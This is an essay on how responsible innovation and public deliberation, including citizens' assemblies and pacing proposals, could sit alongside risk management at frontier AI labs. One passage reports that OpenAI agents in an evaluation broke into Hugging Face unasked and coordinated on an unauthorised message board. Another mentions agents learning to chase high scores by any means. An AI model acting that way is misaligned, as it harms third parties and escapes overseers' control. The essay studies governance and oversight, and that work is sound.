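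Anticipation is one of the four parts of responsible innovation, and safety researchers already do it. But they mostly anticipate harm, which ethics researchers also study. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that people in the field don't always talk about it that way. Even this broad definition excludes research on whether a harmless system is worth building.

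The cultural explanation best fits the labs' choice of risk management. The engineers who wanted to know whether 80% was good enough would be comfortable with a capability threshold, because a team can test for it and then act on the result, which it can't do with a question like "Who chose this purpose?" But the studies of safety and ethics research looked at communities and their papers, not at decisions in labs, and executives might refuse to share power whatever their safety staff had read. If culture were the main obstacle, a lab should behave differently once it gives a senior job to someone with the right training.

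### Miles Brundage at OpenAI

OpenAI employed Brundage, who had studied under Guston, for more than six years. He was first a research scientist, then head of policy research, and finally senior adviser to the executives and board on "AGI readiness".

Brundage writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his teams, among other things, started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. They also led the work on its first system cards, which are public reports on a model's tests and limits. Both changed how OpenAI released its models, but both are about what a finished model might do. Brundage had the right training and a senior job, and he changed the company's practice mostly by improving its risk management.

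Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and gave three reasons. He wanted more time and freedom for research, because OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He wanted to be less biased and wanted people to see him as independent. He had also already told the executives and board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, so he expected to be more useful outside the company. He couldn't say which reason mattered most.

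He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as he left. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist, the other members joined other teams, and some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI disbanded that team too in February 2026, according to a news report that Frimpong cites. Ali and colleagues' interviewees complained about similar reorganisations.

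Brundage's account partly supports several of these explanations. The limits on publishing fit the argument about secrecy, though he thought some limits were reasonable and attributed the difficulty to scrutiny of OpenAI rather than trade secrets. He also noted that people at frontier labs make many decisions that regulation doesn't settle, which fits the argument that outsiders have little leverage over the labs. He called the post essentially his dream job, and had decided about 12 years earlier to devote his life to something close to OpenAI's mission. A company with a strong mission will tend to hire people who share it, and they are unlikely to argue that it should do something else.

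He never said OpenAI had rejected responsible innovation, and still encouraged most people to consider working there. His account does not show whether he ever asked the company to let outsiders question its purpose.

His later career is harder to explain by pressures inside a lab. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants outsiders to audit frontier labs so that the labs don't just assess themselves (Fortune, 2026). On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for auditing whole organisations rather than single models. Such auditors could provide some of the independent judgement missing from the labs' own exercises, but they would mostly judge safety.

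Brundage is still interested in what AI is for. When he left OpenAI, one of his six research topics was how to speed up beneficial uses of AI, including which problems markets would and wouldn't solve unaided. But even after he no longer had an employer to answer to, he put independent checks on safety first. He may have thought the dangers were more urgent.

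## Can they replace risk management when the hazard may be catastrophic?

Responsible innovation and anticipatory governance probably can't replace risk management, because nobody can find a dangerous fault in a model by discussing what the model is for. If the makers of a system can't control it, it may do great harm whatever purpose everyone agreed on. People who expect AI to be catastrophically dangerous therefore have a good reason to settle the question of what it is for later. But risk management isn't enough either, since somebody has to decide to build a model before anyone can test it.

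### The case for putting hazards first

Agreeing on a good purpose for an AI agent does not change what the agent learned to pursue in training. Suppose a lab, several hospitals and a panel of citizens agree that an agent should search for new antibiotics. The agent may have learned a different goal, such as getting a high score by any available means.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

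Finding out why agents do such things takes technical work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log these incidents and examine the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers, to learn what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them. Members of the public can demand such an investigation but can't carry it out. Even specialists lack some of what they need, and *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

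Deliberation is also slow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible mismatch in timing:

time between important changes in AI < time needed to assess a change and respond to it

If important changes reach users every two months and a proper response takes six months, two more changes will arrive before anyone has dealt with the first. According to the paper, this doesn't prove the danger is growing, because existing safeguards may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the system back. The danger grows if capabilities improve faster than people's ability to control them. Still, a month-long citizens' forum, plus the time to prepare it and act on its report, makes responses lag further behind the changes.

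Some people who work on responsible innovation share this worry. According to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024), Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University asked a seminar what happens when a technology's consequences arrive faster than people can innovate their way out of them. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) considers a scenario in which AI improves itself while companies and governments race in secret. It describes responsible innovation as "structurally outmatched" in that scenario, but "insufficient alone" rather than obsolete. An OpenAI research tool drafted the report and Maynard edited it, so it is better read as a position he was willing to publish than as independent research.

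Severity matters as well as speed. A 1% chance of losing a million lives is as bad, on average, as the certain loss of 10,000, so a hazard can deserve priority even if it probably won't happen. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggested that most were not focused on a threat to humanity's existence. But the survey predates the incidents of 2026, and defenders of the hazard-first view need only show that the chance of catastrophe is too large to ignore, even if most researchers disagree with them.

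### The reply: somebody chose to build it

Jack Stilgoe has argued for public involvement in several essays for the journal *Science*. *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* (Stilgoe, 2024) begins with a claim by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible" with AI. Stilgoe replies that if AI will be the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt also expects, it is too important to leave to technology companies, where a very small group of people now makes the decisions.

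Schmidt has a point about what is possible, but people can know what a model can do without knowing whether it is worth having. In an earlier essay, *We need a Weizenbaum test for AI* (2023), Stilgoe proposed judging AI by its consequences for society rather than by how well it imitates a person. He has also complained that talk of catastrophe distracts from AI's more ordinary harms.

The reply to the hazard-first argument is that an uncontrollable system endangers people only if somebody builds it. Before there is anything to test, people choose whether to build it, how fast and for whose benefit. A safety team takes those choices as given. In *Which Way?*, Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018) similarly argue that governing technology in general is less about balancing gains and risks on a given path than about choosing the direction. One of their examples is that military and security work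 receives more public research money worldwide than any other area, which governments could change.

The choice of purpose can also remove a hazard. If the aim is to find antibiotics, the lab might not need a general agent, only a specialised program that proposes molecules and cannot browse the internet or write its own code. Asking early enough what the system is for could therefore improve safety more than spending a year testing a general agent.

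Keeping AI under control would not remove every risk either. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is the raw power it would give, including the power to create other dangerous technologies, rather than the chance that it escapes control. A perfectly obedient system could still be catastrophic, depending on whom it obeys. Philip Inglesant, who teaches responsible innovation, argues in *Responsible AI* (2025) that the more urgent risk is AI that "works as intended" but has social consequences nobody wanted. Risk managers already test for some dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons, but they have much less to offer when a customer uses a reliable product for a lawful purpose that many people oppose.

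A large hazard strengthens the case for asking what a technology is for, since people should want a better reason for accepting a greater danger. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that when companies warn that their own technology threatens humanity's existence, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

However, the reply works less well for a hazard that already exists. Several companies now have very capable models, and one lab's decision not to build another doesn't make its competitors' models safer. People also need technical evidence to judge a purpose well. For example, whether anyone should want an agent that automates AI research depends partly on whether its makers can control it, and only testing can show that.

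### Speeding up the safer technologies

A proposal to change the order in which technologies arrive seems to offer something to both sides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2002, reasoning that people can rarely stop a profitable technology for good. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) built on his idea in *Differential technology development*, advising governments, research funders and companies to speed up technologies that reduce risks and delay those that increase them. They presented this as a principle of responsible innovation, and noted that people in that field had mostly considered one technology at a time.

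They describe three kinds of protective technology, which Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a related book chapter by one of the team, explains with examples like these:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, like the coded locks that make it harder to misuse a nuclear weapon.
- Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but protect people from it, as a vaccine would against an engineered virus.
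- Substitute technologies do the same job with less danger, as solar panels do for coal.

Solar power is the most encouraging example. The price of panels has dropped by about 20% each time the total number sold has doubled, so ten doublings cut it to about 11% of the original. Early buyers helped make panels cheaper for everyone else.

It may also be easier to speed up a protective technology than to hold back a dangerous one. If ten labs each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is safe, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Having many independent decision-makers helps society when the technology is protective, because one willing funder is enough.

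In AI, the obvious application is to develop reliable ways of controlling powerful systems before building the systems themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that governments could help by directing computing power to projects that reduce risk. A lab that wanted an agent to automate its research could build tools that detect sabotage in training and testing before teaching the agent to run whole projects.

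The method needs people to judge correctly which technologies are protective. Sandberg thinks it works best when a technology has simple, direct effects, and badly for general-purpose technologies or in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Frontier AI is a general-purpose technology, and labs and governments often treat it as a race. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives several examples of how hard it can be to judge whether a technology is protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. In 2002 Bostrom himself thought superintelligence was worth speeding up because it could help protect people from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now call work on superintelligence protective.

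Delay is also hard to get right. The usual argument for it, which *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes as widespread among frontier labs, is that going slowly gives people time to reduce the harm. But in a simple model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), faster science makes people safer. Large organisations have the latest defences, while small groups that might attack them get new capabilities *T* years later. If science advances at a rate *g* each year, the defenders' advantage is proportional to (1 + *g*) raised to the power *T*. With a ten-year lag, 2% growth makes the advantage 1.22 times what it would be with no lag, and 4% growth makes it 1.48 times. The advantage disappears if attackers get everything at once, for example because a company publishes a powerful model. The model is also of little use for a lab that loses control of its own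 system, since the danger then starts with the organisation that was supposed to be ahead.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) raises a different problem with moving slowly, that people live with the danger for longer. In an invented example, a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe comes to about 9.6% over 10 months, but a 0.5% monthly chance comes to about 14% over 30 months. Whether a slowdown helps depends on how much safety researchers achieve in the extra time. In a version of the paper's model where they are a quarter as productive as in the main estimate, a ceiling on risk raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. The result also depends on how the model measures risk, so the exact figure matters less than why the probability rises.

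Another way to steer innovation is to make companies pay for harm after it happens. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that this liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. The argument is reasonable for ordinary harms, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs far more than the company is worth.

### Does the order of technologies settle what they are for?

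Differential technology development mostly changes the order in which people take on risks, and doesn't address who chose the goal. The main exception is the search for substitutes, which requires asking what job the dangerous technology does and whether anything else could do it. The British public asked scientists a similar question about what people could do instead. But people looking for substitutes usually don't question the job itself. For example, a funder can compare solar panels with coal without asking how much electricity people should use.

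Sandbrink and colleagues have become more modest in their claims for differential technology development. When they announced the paper online, they said they had considered calling the idea "responsible innovation sequencing" and wanted it to fit into the literature on responsible innovation. The subtitle of the 2022 version of *Differential technology development* called it "a responsible innovation principle". By the end of 2023 they had changed this to "an innovation governance consideration", and the revised abstract said that the approach was "not a substitute for broader responsible innovation governance". The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea and describes its aim as reducing "specific risks" across a group of technologies. This description is fair, and it places the idea within risk management.

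The idea still depends on a view of what is worth protecting. *Beyond defensive technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that defensive technologies preserve the status quo, which may or may not be good. Bostrom's 2002 list included surveillance, which Nielsen notes many people see as a tool of tyranny. Nielsen also objects that the approach treats more technology as the cure for technology, and so shifts power towards the people who build it. A lab that followed it perfectly might become safer while gaining more say over everyone's future.

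### Replacement, absorption or a division of labour?

People who want to consider purposes in decisions about AI disagree about what should happen to risk management. Some would replace it as the main way of governing technology. Others would make questions about purpose part of it, and others still would use one process to judge purposes and another to deal with hazards. The differences are clearest for an imaginary model that the public wants but that fails its safety tests, and for one that passes every test but that the public doesn't want.

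| Approach | Wanted but unsafe | Safe but unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management as labs practise it | Stop | Go ahead |
| Replacement | May go ahead, if nobody finds the fault | Stop |
| Absorption | Stop | Depends on whether the lab counts the objections as a risk |
| Division of labour | Stop | Stop |

Hardly anyone wants labs to give up safety tests. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten came closest to a slogan for replacing risk management in 2021, when they called responsible research and innovation "a move from risk governance to innovation governance". But the stage-gate in Owen and Macnaghten's own case study, the SPICE balloon, began with a criterion about risk, so the phrase probably means that risk should no longer be the main subject. Inglesant takes nearly the same position, arguing that governments' narrow idea of safety ignores AI's wider effects and that people should judge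 AI by how much it benefits humanity.

A lab that replaced risk management with these approaches would have to persuade outsiders that its research agent was worth building, and a good safety result would no longer be enough. But an agent can win public support and still have a hidden fault. *The Luddites' Veto*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that innovators would have to show that their inventions won't disrupt society too much, as well as that they are safe. This requirement could block useful inventions, which often upset people at first. The objection is stronger against a rule for every new product than against one for a few extremely powerful models.

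Maynard's "risk innovation" is the clearest version of absorption. *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces* describes it as treating risk as "a threat to value", where value includes dignity, privacy and autonomy as well as health and money. Developers then ask "risk to whom or what?" and look beyond their own company. A lab could do this fairly quickly by adding a few sections to its existing risk reports, for instance on whether the research agent threatens other people's chance to influence how AI develops.

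This would be an improvement, but it turns every question into one about threats. An agent might pose no threat to anyone's dignity but still use computing power that would do more good in medicine. The questions about purpose can also disappear. In a report on AI and international security, SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats responsible innovation largely as a way for AI developers to "identify, evaluate and address risks". That is natural for an institute concerned with war, but it leaves out much of what Stilgoe and the other founders wanted to add.

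Something similar may have happened to the vocabulary of safety engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people in AI safety have borrowed its terms to support claims nobody can verify, which has weakened standards that would rule out many military uses of AI. If a company can adopt the language of safety without the discipline, it can probably do the same with "responsible innovation".

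*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) supports a form of division of labour between risk management and anticipatory governance. Herrera writes that checks on the safety, accuracy and fairness of individual systems "remain indispensable", but that society also needs to look ahead and steer the money, infrastructure and power behind them. Sandbrink and colleagues come close to this position, since they want to analyse risk first and then put their proposals through a broader review.

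If the review of purposes came first, outsiders would consider whether the lab should build the research agent at all, or only a tool that checks researchers' work. The safety team would then test whatever the outsiders had approved. Either group could stop the project, which is why this is the only approach in the table that stops both imaginary models. It would also spare the technical staff from deciding what society wants and the outsiders from looking for faults in a neural network.

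This arrangement can go wrong if each group does its job only once. Suppose the outsiders approve the checking tool, and six months later testers find that it can run whole projects on its own. The outsiders would now be responsible for a system they had never discussed, so the lab would have to take the decision back to them. That takes time, so a lab in a hurry would be tempted to call the change a technical detail.

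Risk management already has staff, tests and some supporting laws, while almost nobody at a frontier lab has the job of stopping a safe project that isn't worth doing. A lab could announce that it was dividing the work between managing risks and judging purposes, yet carry on much as before unless the people judging purposes had the power to stop projects.

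## How could the public help decide what frontier AI is for?

In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed ways to slow or limit frontier AI. Their proposals also matter for deciding what the technology is for, because people can't redirect a technology they have no way to slow. But a lab can slow down without letting anyone question what it is building or why.

### Making public support a condition

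In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and control it. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

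The second condition is unusual in that the public could refuse a system even if scientists agreed it was safe. People might want to keep their jobs, for example, or see no need for the system.

The statement doesn't specify how strong the support must be or who would measure it. A poll would be the cheapest way to measure it. A comment on plex's 2025 forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* quotes a poll in which 5% of people supported fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI, at least until it was proven safe. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites later polls in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause so that safeguards could catch up, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down.

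These large majorities oppose the present course, but the polls don't show what people want AI to do instead. Their opinions may also change as they learn more, as opinions did in the American citizens' forum on nanotechnology. Frazier (2026) warns in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad idea of how the public would judge particular proposals.

The condition would also limit people to accepting or refusing superintelligence. They would have no way to ask for a specialised program that finds antibiotics.

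### Preparing to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier labs asked for much less in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter soon had 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. One tally he quotes found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

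The letter is a good example of anticipation. Its signatories described a specific future in which AI automates AI research and AI capabilities grow beyond anyone's ability to control them. They did not predict that this would happen, but they wanted to prepare for it.

They reflected less on why anyone should build such systems. They wrote that society might need extra time "to realize AI's potential". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, objected that this phrase assumes AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz thought Soares was too harsh but had a point. He also thought the signatories were right to be vague about the dangers, since this let people with different fears sign the same letter.

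One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, said that democratic processes, rather than individual labs, should decide how fast AI advances. He added that this is impossible unless the public and policymakers know what the labs are training and how they use it internally. Any public decision about what frontier AI is for requires the same knowledge.

Even the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI have called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought coordinated pacing was urgent and probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

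### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole.

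Under the speed limit, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed the first main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Amodei does discuss purpose. He writes that people used to ask whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as though the risks were fixed. He thought the risks depended on the choices of developers and governments, so the question was also how to build AI. This is a fair point, but he only briefly addresses whether to build it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed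 safe AI was possible.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei expects benefits that include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Hardly anyone would object to that aim, but people might well ask whether it requires a general-purpose model that can also do most office work.

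Most of the other criticism has been about speed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China.

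In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who decides. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei is asking for laws, however, so elected governments would have a large role. Governments would decide how fast and how carefully labs may build AI, but the labs would still choose what to build it for.

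### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the day Amodei's sequel appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control, and they give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

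They did say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In a 2023 essay reported on by The Decoder, they and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had already called for the limits and goals of such systems to be set democratically. OpenAI has since consulted the public on how its chatbots should behave, but it still hasn't explained how society would make the larger decision.

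One proposed measure of capability is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But it doesn't measure what the model is used for. Two companies could have models with the same score, and one could use its model to study diseases while the other used its model to write propaganda.

The table compares the four proposals on the dimensions of responsible innovation.

| Proposal | Anticipation | Reflexivity | Inclusion | Responsiveness |
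|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Covers harms from job losses to extinction | Superintelligence is optional | The public can refuse, by a test nobody has defined | A ban until both conditions hold |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Prepares for automated AI research | AI's potential is taken for granted | Asks governments to act | Tools for slowing down, but no slowdown yet |
| Amodei's principles | Mostly loss of control and misuse | Much on how to build AI, little on whether to | Through elected governments | Legal waits and limits |
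| OpenAI's limits | Thresholds for AI beyond human ability | A stated purpose, not open to challenge | "Society" decides, by no stated procedure | Depends on safeguards, with no enforcer |

The last column is the most promising. Many earlier exercises in responsible innovation produced thoughtful advice that nobody had to follow. A public decision about the purposes of AI could have practical effect if governments could check what labs were training and make them wait, and if some public body existed to make that decision.

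Austin thinks any such body must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The labs' own plan does poorly on these criteria. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reports. The labs say it is modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but that organisation answers to a government regulator and theirs would not.

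### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. It typically has 100 to 150 members and meets over several weekends. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, call for one in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They want it to represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both the labs and national governments.

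Landemore and Tang begin with a problem of trust. Labs say they would slow down if their rivals did, and the United States and China in effect say the same. Landemore and Tang see this as a stag hunt, as Brundage does, but in their version the hunt fails if even one hunter leaves.

That makes trust harder as the group grows. Suppose a lab has five rivals and thinks each is 85% likely to keep to a slowdown. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five do is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. So a lab could trust each rival quite a lot and still expect the agreement to fail.

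Landemore and Tang think the players need a way to verify what the others do, and a witness they all believe. Independent evaluators could do some of the verifying. But if the labs hire them and set the risk thresholds, the results won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

An assembly would be more independent, but its members couldn't inspect a data centre themselves, so they would still rely on evaluators. They could, however, help choose the evaluators and question them in public. It is also doubtful that both governments would trust the assembly. If its 150 members matched the world's population, about 26 would be Chinese and six would be American. The US government might not accept a limit on American companies from such a group, and might wonder how freely the Chinese members could speak.

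So the assembly would probably do more to make a slowdown legitimate than to convince rivals that everyone was keeping to it.

How organisers frame the question also matters. In 2021 a global assembly of ordinary people discussed the climate crisis, and the organisers' framing may have steered them towards cutting emissions and away from adapting to a warmer world, a focus that could have favoured richer people. Similarly, asking an assembly how fast frontier AI should advance assumes that it should advance, so members would need the right to change the question.

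### Asking what AI is for

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay from the month before, Landemore proposed asking people directly what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it.

She would do this in three tiers, because nobody knows how much time there is:

1. Chatbots from the big AI companies would put the questions to hundreds of millions of people, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI within months.
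2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly would then approve, change or replace the draft.

If time ran out, there would at least be a draft. Landemore would also report the results by region, so that a global average didn't hide disagreements, such as whether privacy or economic development should come first.

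This is the most inclusive of the recent proposals and the only one built around purposes. Its first tier is the weakest part, because the companies with the greatest interest in the answer would run the consultation through their own products, and people who avoid AI would be hard to reach. Landemore accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy, and that models summarising the answers could distort them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries, and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. She responds that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of starting again.

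But those corrections often took a century or more. Landemore also compares the legal force of her constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, so a lab could sign the constitution and still train its next model as planned. The Declaration has gained influence over decades, but that may be too slow for a technology whose developers are arguing about waits of 14 or 90 days.

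### What assemblies on AI have done so far

Governments and charities have held a few assemblies on AI, with modest results. The most influential was in Taiwan in March 2024, while Tang was minister. About 450 people, recruited through random text messages, spent a day online discussing how to use AI against false information. Tang credits the process with helping to shape a law passed that July, which made large online platforms verify who was paying for their advertisements. The assembly had a narrow subject, and officials wanted an answer because they had a law to write.

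Belgium took up a broader question in early 2024, when 60 people chosen by lot met for three weekends to discuss the role of AI in the European Union. European negotiators had agreed on the main text of the AI Act the previous December, so the participants could mostly advise on what should come next. In Britain, 11 people chosen by lot followed the public events around the government's AI safety summit in November 2023. They recommended giving citizens a continuing role in AI policy, but had no formal part in the summit.

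Companies have run much larger exercises. Landemore notes that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in Meta's forum on harassment in virtual reality. But none of these events, public or private, let people decide whether a lab should train a frontier model.

Assemblies on other subjects show how much their influence depends on the government that receives the advice. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended loosening the country's abortion laws in 2017. The government called a referendum, and voters approved the change the following year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on 150 citizens' climate proposals "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. Landemore cites both countries as proof that the process works, and it does, but only the Irish government tied it firmly to a decision.

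### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that these calls are weakly justified, because decisions about AI don't generally need the kind of public authorisation that a state needs to use its power. He also thinks that participation duplicates existing institutions and takes so much time and money that it creates new injustices, and that participants can be morally short-sighted. He thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices its supporters care about, and would prefer to make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

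His argument about authorisation is convincing for ordinary software, since nobody needs a public vote to sell a program that recommends films. It is less convincing for companies whose leaders say they may build something beyond human control, especially when some of those leaders also say that society must decide how far to go.

The objection that assemblies duplicate legislatures is more serious. Legislatures already exist to settle disputes about what society wants, as European legislators did when they banned some uses of AI. A supporter of assemblies could reply that the US Congress has left a gap, and Austin complains that companies and officials are filling it in private meetings. But a legislature that won't act on AI may not act on an assembly's advice either. An assembly is therefore most useful when it advises a body that has to respond, which is fairly close to what Himmelreich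 recommends.

It would also help with Austin's criterion of accountability. Members chosen by lot can be representative and can meet in public, but voters can't remove them if they decide badly. If an elected government had to accept the members' advice or explain its refusal, voters could hold it to account.

Organisers can reduce the burden on participants by paying them and covering childcare, though this doesn't always produce a fair sample. Himmelreich's worry about short-sightedness is harder to answer. People who spend three weekends discussing AI may come to think it deserves more money or attention than hospitals, because they weren't asked to consider hospitals as well.

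Specialists would still have to investigate incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, partly because some of the evidence may be too dangerous to share widely. But an assembly could decide beforehand how much danger people would accept, and for what benefits. It could also limit what officials may do in an emergency, and later judge whether they stayed within those limits.

### An illustration: two gates before a training run

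The stage-gate for SPICE, the British geoengineering project, offers a way to combine these ideas. The following example is an illustration, not an existing proposal. Suppose a lab wants to train a very large model that could do most of its researchers' jobs, and the law requires the lab to pass two gates first.

Unlike the SPICE gate, the first gate would come before the lab committed computing power to the training run, and it would be about the run's purpose. A public body would choose 100 people by lot, excluding anyone with a financial stake in an AI company, and pay them. They would hear from the lab, safety researchers, people whose work might disappear and someone with a different use for the computing power.

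The lab would have to say what the model was for, who would gain or lose, what narrower tool might do the job and what evidence would change its mind. It would fail if:

- its stated purpose was so broad that it would fit any model, such as "to benefit humanity"
- it hadn't seriously compared the model with an alternative
- fewer than 60 of the 100 members voted in favour

The 60-vote rule exists because members chosen by lot may not match the public exactly. If the public would split evenly after studying the issue, 100 randomly chosen members would cast 60 or more votes in favour about 3% of the time. If 65% of the public would support the project, it would pass nearly nine times in ten. These figures are for independent votes, although members would influence one another. The lab would win approval more easily under a simple majority, but a project that split the public evenly would then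 pass about half the time.

The members could also approve part of the plan, such as a tool that checks researchers' work but can't run a project.

The second gate would come just before training and adapt the five SPICE criteria:

| SPICE criterion | What the lab would have to show | What would count as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified and acceptable | Tests of earlier models, a forecast of the new one's dangerous abilities, and safeguards to match | Independent evaluators can't confirm that the safeguards are good enough |
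| Regulations followed | Compliance with the law and with the lab's own safety framework | An unresolved breach, or a safety threshold loosened after the lab applied |
| Purpose explained clearly | A public account of the purpose approved at the first gate, and of who stands to make money | A changed purpose, or a hidden financial interest |
| Uses and effects described, with a later review | Likely uses, including inside the lab, and dates for checking them again | No plan to stop partway if the model can do more than expected |
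| Public views sought | What workers, users and people who avoid AI think, and how the lab responded | Asking only customers, or ignoring objections without explanation |

A panel of nine could judge this evidence: four technical evaluators whom the lab doesn't pay, two specialists in law and social effects, and three members of the original assembly. The evaluators alone would decide the first criterion, so the other members couldn't overrule a finding of danger. The three assembly members would check that the lab was still building what they had approved. If the lab failed any criterion, a regulator would stop the run until the lab had fixed the problem. A change of purpose would send the project back to the full assembly.

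The delay could be long. If each assembly took three months and a lab started a large run every three months, the lab would always be waiting for an assembly to finish. The assembly could instead approve a purpose for a year, and the smaller panel could check each run for that purpose.

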